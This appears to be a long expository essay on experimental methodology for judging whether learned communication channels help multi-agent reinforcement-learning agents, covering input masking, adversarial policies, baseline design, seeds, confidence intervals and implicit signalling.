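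ResNet-50 needs a complete grid of pixels, so an experimenter who removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, so the experimenter can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original answers. Training on images with missing patches made little difference to the transformer but helped ResNet-50 a great deal.

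A result within one architecture suggests that the encoding of missing inputs matters, though transformers may also be sturdier networks. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) masks and pads the input to each layer of ResNet-50 so that the network relies mainly on the visible regions. The modified network kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the image missing.

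The choice of filler also affects the results. Jain and colleagues used eight different fill colours with LIME, a popular method for explaining an image classifier's decisions by hiding parts of the image. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours were hardly more alike than random ones. An experimenter who zeroes messages could similarly try several constants. If the drop in return varies widely between them, much of it probably comes from the replacement itself.

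More recent results on medical data are less encouraging about omitting parts of the input. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured how much masking parts of the input changes the mix of predicted diagnoses. On brain scans, masking shifted a vision transformer's predictions towards "healthy" even when a tumour was still visible.

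| Treatment of the brain-scan classifier | Shift in the mix of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Masked patches painted black | 0.170 |
| Attention restricted to the visible patches | 0.150 |
| Further training on masked scans | 0.0007 |
| Linear correction to the outputs, network unchanged | 0.0088 |

Having the transformer ignore the masked patches barely helped here, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Jain and colleagues. The linear correction removed about 95% of the shift without changing the network. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial skew in the outputs rather than a deep failure to interpret the remaining input.

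A constant-message agent like the one described earlier has this fault. Its correct score is 4o − 3m − 3, so zeroing the message raises every score by 3, and subtracting 3 would restore perfect play. The medical result is harder to interpret because the measure compares only totals, so a classifier could predict the right number of tumours but assign them to the wrong patients. This is less of a worry because Sridhar and colleagues report that the correction didn't reduce accuracy.

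Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe a system whose input is about as small as a typical message. It uses boosted decision trees, not a neural network, to combine five scores from detectors of AI-generated images. Each score runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "AI-generated". In an early version, a detector that failed to read an image returned 0, so the combining model treated the failure as strong evidence that the image was real. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, cite a similar example from medicine, where zero is a poor substitute for a missing blood sugar reading.

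Singh and colleagues switched to an explicit marker for "missing", which this kind of model accepts, but the marker had never appeared in the model's training data. With all five scores missing, the model gave a probability of 0.9995 that the image was AI-generated. With four missing and the fifth detector's output being "real", it still gave 0.9985. The marker distinguished a crash from a low score, but the model's response to it was arbitrary. A "no message" symbol that listeners never received in training would have the same weakness.

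### A robot distracted by an irrelevant person

All of these systems make a single prediction, whereas an agent acts repeatedly. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents in a situation much like having a channel that carries nothing useful.

In one simulation, a robot has to move two boxes to a cart while a person walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot's input includes the person's position, which is irrelevant to the task because the person cannot touch the robot or its boxes. The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 at every step, so its return can approach 6. An episode ends after 500 steps if the robot hasn't finished.

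Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who took random steps. All five came close to the maximum return. They then fixed each robot's weights and trained three new controllers for the person, rewarding them when the robot did badly. The robots' mean returns fell by as much as 126%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because a robot that does nothing for the whole episode loses 2.5 points. Typically the person loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one episode the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

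Some of these controllers also worked on robots they had never been trained against. One lowered another robot's mean return by 6.05 points, more than the entire reward for the task.

The cause seems to be where the person went during training. Someone who picks a new random direction at every step doesn't get far, so the robots had little experience of a person in the corners of the map. Lim and Soh trained another set of robots beside a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered much more ground. The effect disappeared for these robots, and their mean returns against all fifteen adversarial controllers stayed between 5.27 and 5.60.

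Neither set of robots learned to disconnect the person's position, which was an irrelevant input. The first-layer weights on it never shrank to zero, even in the robots that the person could no longer disrupt. This limits the weight measure that Lowe and colleagues suggest, because large weights on a message don't show that changing the message will do any damage.

The experiment has the same weakness as tests with adversarial images, because Lim and Soh searched for the behaviour that hurt performance most. They don't report how the original robots performed alongside the wider-ranging walker, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unfamiliar person causes trouble without meaning to. But the search involved little more than choosing where to stand on a small map. An ordinary passer-by could easily end up in the same corner, whereas random noise would almost never reproduce an adversarial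 image.

It is also unclear whether Lim and Soh trained new adversaries against the second set of robots. If they reused the old adversaries, the robots may have learned to resist only those.

### When hiding an input helps

Lim and Soh were following up *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which describes attacks on simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the runner for at least 680 million steps of play. Gleave and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps. This blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched.

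To confirm that the runner fell because of what it observed, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it at test time, without training the runner further. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant typical starting position, so the runner received a familiar value instead of zeros.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate, runner sees it | Blocker's win rate, position hidden |
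|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the input was hidden, the runner lost 31 points against the normal blocker and gained 85 against the adversarial one. The network's weights and the replacement value were the same in both cases, so the effect of removing an input depends on what the input would have contained as well as on the network. If a communication channel is removed, a rise in return is therefore as much a sign that the agent was listening as a fall is.

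The second row helps explain the first. The runner wins 99% of the time there with the blocker's position hidden, so the constant did not stop it from running. Its losses to the normal blocker therefore probably come mostly from being unable to see an opponent it has to dodge. But the runner had no chance to learn to play blind, and without a runner trained that way, we can't tell how much of the 31 points is due to the missing information.

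Gleave and colleagues then tested the premise of the 2019 warning more directly, by checking whether their adversaries won only because they were unfamiliar. They also tried opponents that moved at random and opponents that went limp, neither optimised to cause harm. These won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. To measure how unfamiliar the opponents were to the runner, the researchers fitted a statistical model to its internal activity during normal play. Under that model, the activity that random opponents produced was only slightly more probable than the activity the adversary produced. Both kinds of activity were well outside the normal range, but only the adversary made the runner fall.

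This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs needn't break a policy. But a limp opponent is also very easy to beat, so a runner could lose much of its skill and still cross the line. In a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time. The unfamiliar goalkeeper may have made the kicker play worse, or the kicker may miss that often anyway.

### From pixels and opponents to messages

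The boxes-and-cart task is the closest match to a listener with a useless channel. The rest of the robot's input contained everything it needed, but some values of an irrelevant input still kept it from completing the task. So Lowe and colleagues were right that changing a useless input can make a fixed agent fail. Whether setting the input to zeros has this effect must be checked separately for each agent.

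The size of the ImageNet effect does not predict the size of the effect in agents. Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the network's only input, whereas a listener with zeroed messages keeps its whole observation. Blanked-out patches also have edges and shapes that a classifier can mistake for objects, which a short row of zeros lacks. Unlike a classifier, though, an agent can compound an error over hundreds of steps.

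Limiting an attacker to a few input numbers gives some protection against deliberate attacks, but little assurance. Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries won far less often in sumo between four-legged robots, where they controlled 15 of the victim's input numbers, than between humanoids, where they controlled 24. However, the two bodies differ in much more than this count, and Lim and Soh's adversaries succeeded with little more than a pair of coordinates. Many message channels are similarly small.

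The effect of removing a channel should also depend on how agents receive messages. If a listener uses attention over its teammates, an experimenter can leave a teammate out instead of filling its place with zeros, as Jain and colleagues did with patches. That may well do less harm, but the brain-scan results are a reason to check whether it does.

Lim and Soh's robots tolerated the irrelevant person everywhere if they had met that person in many places during training. Likewise, a speaker that sends many different useless messages may teach its listener to cope with any of them. This suggests that the listeners most at risk are those whose speakers always send the same symbol, because they get no such practice. The earlier arithmetic for one-hot messages also suggests this. But the wider-ranging person protected the robots by visiting, during training, the places where the adversaries would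 later stand. A one-hot message is never a row of zeros, so even a speaker that varies its messages gives its listener no practice with that input.

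## Training separate agents with and without the channel

When the baseline agents train from scratch without the channel, both groups play under the conditions they trained in, so neither receives unfamiliar inputs. Lowe and colleagues recommend this comparison for measuring what a channel adds.

### The procedure

1. Fix the task, the learning algorithm and the number of training steps.
2. Decide how to make the channel unusable for the baseline agents.
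3. Search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, separately for each version and with equal effort.
4. Train many runs of each version, every one from new random weights.
5. Test the agents from each run under the condition they trained in.
6. Report the difference between the two averages, with an interval for its uncertainty.

Suppose we train each version n times and score each run by its average over many test episodes. Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean scores of the runs with and without the channel, and let s₁ and s₂ be the corresponding standard deviations between runs. The estimated value of the channel is x̄ − ȳ, with a standard error of √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n). A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

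*Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* follows this recommendation. Two agents search a 15×15 grid with 25 obstacles for a goal. Each sees only the 8×8 area around it and can send one of 1,024 symbols at every step. The researchers also trained separate agents without a channel, and these earned clearly less reward and took longer to finish. In another test, they randomly erased symbols sent by agents that had trained on a perfect channel. They describe the loss of performance as acceptable when half of the symbols were missing. Someone who saw only the erasure test might conclude that the channel hardly mattered.

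### Three ways to silence the baseline

"Without a channel" can mean several things, and each version holds different things constant.

The simplest way to build agents without the channel is to delete the message input, and usually the message output as well. The agent's network then computes π(a | o) and is slightly smaller, so this method does not rule out Lazaridou and Baroni's concern that the extra capacity from a channel may itself help agents learn. In many designs, one network chooses both actions and messages, so deleting the message output also changes what the shared layers learn.

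A second option is to keep the message input but always feed it the same dummy value. If that value is zero, the weights on the input add nothing to the score and receive no gradient, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. The network has as many weights as the communicating one, but it computes the same kind of function as a network with the input deleted. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used this design, training its silent agents with every message slot set to zero.

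A nonzero dummy symbol acts as a second bias, like the constant message in the three-weight network described earlier. This doesn't harm the baseline's test score, because the agents still receive the symbol at test time. But it can change how fast the agents learn. When m = 1 and both weights take equal steps, the sum u + b moves twice as fast as b would alone.

In scrambled-message training, the experimenter replaces every message with a random legal symbol before it reaches the listener, during both training and testing. This removes only the connection between the message sent and the message received. The listener keeps its full network and still sees every symbol in the vocabulary, and the speaker still learns to choose messages.

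With scrambling, the listener also has to learn to ignore the noise, which may slow its learning and make the channel look more valuable than it is. A random symbol can be useful, too, if several agents see the same one. For example, two teammates might have to leave through the same door, left or right, while an opponent guards one of the doors. If the teammates choose independently, they can guarantee at most a 25% chance of escape. If both see the same random symbol, they can use it as a shared coin toss and escape half the time. Drawing a separate random symbol for each agent prevents this coordination.

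| Baseline | Network size | Messages received in training | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input deleted | smaller | none | capacity and shared layers differ |
| Dummy value of zero | same | always zero | message weights do nothing |
| Other dummy symbol | same | one constant symbol | acts as a second bias |
| Scrambled messages | same | random legal symbols | adds noise, or a shared coin toss |

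Scrambling is the best of these baselines for detecting whether the content of messages matters, because it changes the least besides that content. Deletion better suits a designer deciding whether to build a channel at all, since the alternative in practice is an agent without one.

Extra training objectives can confound comparisons with any of these baselines. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares agents that don't communicate with four kinds that do. Three of the four also train on another objective, such as describing observations in language or reconstructing them from messages. Only the fourth kind learns its messages from the reward alone, so only its comparison with the agents that don't communicate fairly measures the effect of the channel itself.

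### Matrix games in which the messages earned nothing

Lowe and colleagues used scrambled-message training on a family of small games. In each round, two agents see two reward tables, one for each agent, which list that agent's reward for every combination of actions. The entries are drawn at random each round, with mean 0 and variance 3. Because the tables differ, the agents' interests overlap only in part. The agents take turns sending one symbol each, then act simultaneously. The games come in three sizes: 2 actions per agent with 4 symbols, 4 actions with 6 symbols, and 8 actions with 10 symbols.

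Besides the normal and scrambled versions, Lowe and colleagues trained two others to find out where the messages came from. The table gives average rewards over the last 10,000 games of training and a measure called speaker consistency.

| Version | Reward, 2×2 | Reward, 4×4 | Reward, 8×8 | Consistency, 2×2 | Consistency, 4×4 | Consistency, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
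| Scrambled messages | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Agents with scrambled messages earned practically the same reward as normal agents, with differences of 0.01, 0.03 and −0.01. Lowe and colleagues report margins of twice the standard error, and combining them gives uncertainties of about ±0.11, ±0.11 and ±0.14 for these differences. The comparison therefore rules out a large benefit from the messages, but a benefit of up to roughly a tenth of the reward could have gone undetected. Lowe and colleagues also found that changing a message almost never changed what the other agent did, which makes even a benefit of that size unlikely.

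Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action. It is the mutual information between the two,

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

summed over all actions a and messages m. It is 0 when the message and the action are unrelated. With two equally common actions, its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. A value of 0.20 is therefore a substantial correlation, and agents whose messages never reached anyone developed it just as strongly as normal agents did. Usefulness to the listener can't explain it.

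Lowe and colleagues traced the correlation to the network's structure. Their agents compute actions and messages from the same hidden layers, with separate final output layers. For an agent to choose actions well, the shared layers have to represent situations differently when they call for different actions. The message layer takes these same representations as input, so the message tends to vary with the action.

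A simple example shows why this happens even without training the message layer. Suppose the last shared layer outputs a single number h, which is +1 when the agent is about to choose A and −1 when it is about to choose B. The score of symbol k is vₖh, where the weights vₖ are random. The highest-scoring symbol is the one with the largest weight for A and the one with the smallest weight for B. These symbols are different, so the message reveals the action perfectly.

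The last two rows of the table show tests of this explanation. When Lowe and colleagues left the message output at its random starting weights, the correlation remained. When they gave messages their own network with no shared layers, the correlation almost vanished, while rewards stayed about the same. In the 4×4 games it was still 0.12, compared with 0.008 for random messages, although they write that it disappears completely. Some correlation is to be expected, because the separate message network receives the same reward tables as the action network.

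The pattern isn't specific to one learning algorithm or to agents without memory, since it also appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned with A2C, a different policy-gradient method. Inspecting these agents' messages would have revealed orderly signals about upcoming actions, but only the comparison with agents trained without the channel showed that the signals didn't increase rewards.

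### When a gain in reward counts as evidence

Lowe and colleagues argue that if adding a channel increases agents' reward, the agents are communicating, because messages can raise the reward only by changing behaviour. They also hold that agents can communicate without such a gain.

Comparing agents trained with and without the channel measures the value of the messages only if the messages are the only relevant difference between the two versions. Extra capacity, a second bias term or a shared random signal could each produce a gain without any message describing what its sender sees. It helps to train two baselines, one with the channel input deleted and one with the messages scrambled. If agents with a working channel beat the first but only match the second, the benefit comes from having a channel and not from the content of the messages.

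Agents may communicate even when the channel brings no gain, because they could also solve the task another way. Suppose two agents earn a point if they both go through the same one of two identical doors. In one pair, the speaker names a door at random and both agents go through it. Another pair, trained without a channel, learns always to go left. Both pairs succeed every time, so the value of the channel is 0, but the first pair does communicate and would often fail without its messages.

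The matrix games include a similar case. In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents get rewards only if they choose the same event, but each prefers a different one. The rewards are 2 and 1 for one event, and 1 and 2 for the other. When the agents played this same game in every round, they averaged 1.5 per agent, the highest average possible. Their messages had a speaker consistency of 0. They had settled on one event by habit, so a channel could not raise their average reward.

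### Choosing tools for fruit

The channel clearly helps in a game from *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019). One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, each described by a list of properties. The agents take turns either sending one of ten symbols or ending the game by choosing a tool. Both earn 1 if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit, and 0 otherwise.

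Bouchacourt and Baroni trained baseline agents that always received the same dummy message. They trained agents with and without memory of earlier turns, both in the baseline and with the channel. The table gives the percentage of games won on new examples of familiar fruits.

| | No communication | With communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 84.8% | 96.9% | 12.1 points |
| With memory | 88.5% | 97.4% | 8.9 points |

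On fruits from categories that never appeared in training, the differences were 10.5 and 7.6 points. The silent agents did much better than guessing, which would win about half of the games. Some tools are useful for most fruits, and without memory the agent that sees the tools picked the one that was better on average.

Memory helped the silent agents more than the others because an agent can reveal something by continuing when it could have stopped, so the label "no communication" is not strictly accurate. Bouchacourt and Baroni describe games in which the agent with the tools continued if the first tool had a round end, and its partner used that to choose. The 8.9-point difference therefore measures how much the symbols help agents that already have a crude way of signalling, not how much communication helps compared with none at all.

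They also checked whether the silent agents had come to rely on the dummy message as a constant bias. They replaced it with other symbols and measured how much the agents' behaviour changed, using a score called Message Effect. For agents without memory, the score was between 0.05 and 0.13 for silent agents and between 3.9 and 5.0 for communicating ones, so the silent agents were evidently not relying on the dummy.

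The baseline's score would have been valid even if they had been, because these agents still received the dummy message during testing. The check is more interesting as evidence about distribution shift. The silent agents had trained on only one message, so at least nine of the ten possible replacements were new to them. Their behaviour barely changed, although the three-weight example showed that changing a constant input can break a network.

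### Which runs count

The averages in that table include only runs that scored above 85% on a validation set of five fruit categories the agents had not trained on. Bouchacourt and Baroni don't state how many runs they started with or how many they kept.

The threshold is almost exactly the average test score of the silent agents without memory, 84.8%, so whether such a run passed may have depended partly on luck. Validation used 1,200 games, which gives a run with a true success rate of 85% a standard error of about one point. But the silent runs that passed had very similar test scores, with a standard error of only 0.09 points between them, so discarding a few that narrowly missed the threshold probably changed the average little.

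The rule matters more for agents with a channel. Agents that never learned to use their messages would choose the tool that is better on average and score about 85%. The threshold would remove many of these runs, in which the channel failed to help. If a fifth of all runs with a channel had ended this way, the channel's average gain without memory would be about 9.7 points instead of 12.1. The published difference is therefore best read as the value of the channel when agents learn to use it.

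Applying the same threshold to both versions doesn't solve this problem, because it can affect them differently when their typical scores differ. It is safer to report every run and give the share of successful runs separately.

Chauhan and Bera trained separate agents for their two robot arms with a learned channel and without any messages, using 25 runs in each condition. In both conditions, most runs ended either near full success or near a low floor. Only a few more runs ended near full success with the channel than without it. Averaging only the successful runs would have hidden how small that difference was.

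### Equal budgets and equal tuning

The result can depend on how long the agents train. Chauhan and Bera report that their learned senders used only one symbol until roughly 2 million steps, and that one channel's success rate rose from 0.38 early in training to 0.98 by 13 million steps. A shorter experiment would have made that channel look useless. Researchers should train both versions for the same number of steps and show the learning curves, since a channel may speed up learning without changing final performance.

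Zhao and colleagues studied agents that can ask a teammate for a specific part of what it observes. They trained every version for 10 million steps on a set of StarCraft II battles. Another of their tasks, in which six attackers try to disrupt a simulated company network, shows how much a channel's value can depend on the learning algorithm. They used two closely related algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO. In IPPO, each agent estimates its expected return from its own information, while MAPPO estimates it from the whole team's information during training.

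| Algorithm | Trained without messages | Trained with HiComm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 1,436 | 1,527 | 91 |
| MAPPO | 990 | 1,941 | 951 |

The same channel appears ten times as valuable under MAPPO as under IPPO. Much of this difference arises because the silent MAPPO agents scored 446 points below the silent IPPO agents, which reached 1,436. The MAPPO agents with the channel beat the silent IPPO agents by 505 points. This figure is also uncertain, because the results table has no intervals and the two rows may involve different opponents. The paper describes the fixed defenders as an IPPO policy in one place and as an IPPO or MAPPO policy in another.

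A baseline retrained without the channel can also fail to learn the task. In Chauhan and Bera's task with an aerial observer and a ground vehicle, the silent vehicles learned to stand still and never reached the goal. They therefore measured the channel's benefit against their scripted controller, which drives to one of the four sectors, and the measured benefit fell from 0.98 to 0.74. Comparing silent agents with a simple hand-written strategy is an easy way to check whether they have learned anything.

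Poor training settings are a common cause of weak baselines. For example, many algorithms limit how far one update can change the policy. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, tightening this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms on one task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them above a competitor that had been ahead.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found such reversals on a larger scale. They used 114 datasets to tune ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. On the 49 datasets where they could compare their results with those from the original settings, tuning reversed the order of two well-known methods. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often comes near the bottom in published rankings, also became much more competitive. These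 agents don't communicate, but uneven tuning can also distort a comparison between agents with and without a channel, because a researcher who invents a channel will naturally spend more time tuning the version that has it.

Using identical settings for both versions can favor one of them, because a learning rate that suits agents with messages may not suit agents without them. A fair comparison requires trying the same number of settings for each version and then training new runs with the chosen ones. Reporting the best runs from the search instead would inflate both averages, especially that of the more variable version.

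Researchers also need to decide in advance which point in training they will score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that seemed better than an older one because its developers had reported the best score it reached during training. The older algorithm scored higher at the end of training. A single final score can also be noisy, so *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) averages each run over its last several checkpoints.

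### How many runs

Reinforcement learning results vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers typically use 3 to 10 seeds.

The required number depends on the size of the effect. If scores have standard deviation σ between runs, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level needs about

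n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

runs of each version. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from using reinforcement learning to refine existing models, works this out for σ = 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 runs per version, 3 points needs 44, and 2 points needs 99.

Communicating agents can vary much more than that, because some runs discover a useful protocol and others don't. The intervals that Chauhan and Bera report for the robot arms imply a standard deviation of about 0.3, six times as large. They measured a gain of 0.068 from the learned channel, and confirming a true gain of that size would take roughly 300 runs of each version.

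As with Hill and colleagues' grid game, more test episodes can't replace more training runs. Lowe and colleagues tested trained agents on 1,000 games for each of 10 seeds, so the sample size for a claim about what training produces is 10 rather than 10,000. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about test prompts for language models.

Small samples can also make results look too certain. *CRAX* trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as seeds were added. Its half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first runs happened to score similarly. These intervals are for a single algorithm. When comparing two versions with similar scores and spread, a half-width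 of 22% for each becomes about 31% for the difference, so five runs of each would usually miss a channel that raises the score by 10%.

Two common ways to calculate an interval are the t-interval and the bootstrap. The t-interval uses the standard error and assumes that average scores roughly follow a bell curve. The bootstrap draws n runs at random from the n available, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default because the method assumes less about the scores, but notes that it usually needs more data to give a tight interval. The paper recommends t-intervals where the data fit their assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

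The interval should describe the difference between the versions, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero. Some researchers pair their runs by giving both versions the same seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this with 50 seeds and bootstraps the 50 differences. Pairing narrows the interval more when paired runs turn out more alike. For Chauhan and Bera's robot arms, pairing gave an interval of ±0.163, while independent runs with the same spread would have given about ±0.18.

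Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, but it can hide the benefit of a channel. Suppose all 20 runs with a channel reach 100% success, while 16 of the 20 runs without one reach 100% and the other 4 reach 0%. The channel raises the ordinary mean by 20 points, but the interquartile mean is 100% for both versions because it discards the five lowest runs in each. Since J is an average return, the ordinary mean should come first, with the interquartile mean beside it.

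A non-significant difference doesn't show that a channel is worthless, and Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting the range of effects consistent with the data instead of a verdict. Chauhan and Bera did this for their learned channel and calculated that its gain was unlikely to exceed 0.202. The scripted sender with the same four symbols gained 0.441. The data are therefore consistent with a moderately useful learned channel, but not with one as good as the script.

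The main obstacle to this training is computing time. Zhao and colleagues report that one run of their StarCraft task takes about 48 hours on a machine with four graphics processors. Twenty runs with a channel and twenty without would occupy that machine for 80 days, not counting any tuning.

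## What the retrained comparison leaves undetermined

More runs and fairer tuning improve the estimate of J(with) − J(without), but the baseline still consists of different agents, which start from different weights, encounter different situations and learn different habits. The comparison therefore measures how much training benefits from a channel, but not what a given trained agent does with its messages.

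Suppose training with a channel produces two kinds of agent pairs equally often. Pairs that learn to use the channel score 10, but only 4 when an experimenter zeroes their messages. Pairs that ignore the channel score 6 whether or not their messages are zeroed, and so do pairs trained without one. J(with) averages 8, so the value of the channel is 2, even though half the pairs gained 4 and the other half gained nothing. Chauhan and Bera's robot arms had a similar split between runs that was not visible in the average.

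In this example, a pair's own score is enough to tell whether it relies on its messages or ignores them. If a pair of each kind had the same score, the retrained comparison couldn't distinguish them, because J(without) comes entirely from other agents and the difference would be the same for both pairs.

The reply to this objection is that people often do want to know about the training process. A designer deciding whether to fit robots with radios needs to know how well robots could learn to work without them. Someone comparing two algorithms needs the same information about each. Removing the channel at test time would mislead here even without distribution shift, because an algorithm whose agents perform far worse without messages would look better at producing communication.

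The reply is convincing for these uses, and Lowe and colleagues recommend retraining for the second. But they describe the gain in reward from adding a channel as less applicable when researchers compare how two policies communicate. Someone who has one trained team can't use that gain to find out whether a faulty message could mislead the team.

### Agents that signal without a channel

Agents without a message input may still communicate. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained simulated agents that moved among coloured landmarks. Each agent had private goals, some of which required another agent to go somewhere. The agents could send symbols from a vocabulary of 20 and direct their gaze. Without symbols, they learned to point and to guide one another. Without those signals either, an agent could still push its partner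 to the right place.

*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) calls an agent's position an implicit signal if teammates can observe it, and reserves "explicit communication" for messages over a dedicated channel. Retraining agents without the channel removes only explicit communication.

Suppose two agents have to meet at one of several landmarks, and only one of them knows which. With a channel, the informed agent names the landmark and the pair scores 95. When an experimenter zeroes the messages, the other agent guesses and the pair scores 40. In a pair trained without a channel, the uninformed agent learns to follow its partner, and the pair scores 93. The removal drop is 55 and the value of the channel is 2. Both figures are correct, because the first pair depends heavily on its channel even though a pair trained without one scores almost as well.

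The card game Hanabi is a real example. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they may communicate only by giving hints about the colours or ranks in another player's hand. The choice of hint can carry extra information if the players share a code. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a code into their agents, which then learned what to send through it.

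Their most successful version lets one hint carry a separate message to each teammate. Suppose there are eight possible messages, numbered 0 to 7, and player A wants to send 3 to B, 5 to C and 6 to D. These add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so A gives the hint that stands for 6. B sees the hands of C and D and works out that their messages are 5 and 6. B subtracts both from 6, which gives −5, then adds 8 to get 3. C and D decode their own messages in the same way.

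In four-player Hanabi, the agents with the code averaged 24.91 points out of 25. The best earlier learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues cite scored 23.81. If agents with a free message channel scored a perfect 25, the channel would appear to be worth 1.19 points against the earlier algorithm but only 0.09 against the agents with the code. The value of a channel depends on how well agents without it learn to replace it.

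The score of 24.91 is the best of more than three runs, so typical agents may do somewhat worse. These agents are also not strictly a retrained baseline, because they first trained with a direct message channel. Wang and colleagues then translated the learned messages into hints and trained the agents further under the normal rules.

### Gains that remain after the messages stop

A channel can help agents learn even if they don't need it afterwards. In the method that Li and colleagues use to phase out sharing, each agent receives a mixture

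v̄ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v,

where v is information that its teammates actually share and v̂ is its own reconstruction of that information. The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. A second training objective makes the reconstruction more accurate, and it also shapes the shared information itself, so agents learn to share things that their teammates can work out for themselves. *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method, in which agents select and share information during training but make decisions from their own observations alone.

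Once α reaches 1, the real messages have no weight, so cutting them changes nothing. Suppose agents trained this way win 80% of their games, while agents trained without messages win 60%. J(with) and J(zeroed) are both 80, and J(without) is 60. The value of the channel is 20 points, although the agents use no messages once trained.

This is a counterexample to Lowe and colleagues' view that a gain in reward is sufficient evidence of communication. They are right that messages can raise the reward only by changing behaviour, but that change may have happened entirely during training.

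In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some of the benefit arose without messages, even during training. Four agents hunt two prey on an 18×18 grid. Each agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, and every step carries a one-point penalty. A rule-based program briefly describes what each agent sees, such as the direction of a prey. Some agents also train to produce these descriptions and to match them with observations.

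The researchers varied language training and communication separately, with seven runs of each version. Language training improved the performance of both agents that sent nothing and agents that received the program's perfect descriptions as messages. The extra objectives also adjust the parts of the network that process observations, which is probably why they can help an agent that never receives a message. The paper shows these results as learning curves, so the scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

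| | No messages | Perfect messages |
|---|---|---|
| No language training | −60 | −42 |
| Language training | −50 | −35 |

The best agents score 25 points higher than the worst, but language training alone provides 10 of those points. The channel adds 15 points for agents with language training and 18 for agents without it. A researcher who adds a channel and a new training objective together, and compares the result only with agents that have neither, would credit the channel with all 25 points.

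### Better messages or better actions

Lowe and colleagues warn that an algorithm may score higher simply because it teaches agents to act better. Suppose agents trained with algorithm P score 70 with a channel and 50 when retrained without one, while agents trained with algorithm Q score 85 and 75. Q is the better algorithm, but its channel adds only 10 points, compared with 20 for P. Comparing only the scores with a channel, 85 and 70, would not show this.

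Even so, the 20-point difference doesn't show how P's agents use their messages now. If they still score 67 with their messages zeroed, removing the messages lowers their score by only 3 points. Perhaps messages led them to rewarding situations early in training, and they then learned to act well there without messages. Or they may still use messages often, but in situations where a wrong choice barely lowers the score.

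A channel that carries useful information can also get a value of 0, because agents may fail to learn to use the information in that form. Li and colleagues gave agents extra information during a StarCraft battle and compared them with agents trained by ordinary QMIX. Giving each agent the complete state of the battle didn't help. An average of its teammates' internal states helped a little, and an average weighted towards the most relevant teammates helped significantly. Similarly, the hunting agents did worse when they sent each other raw observations than when they sent short descriptions, although the program computes the descriptions from those same observations.

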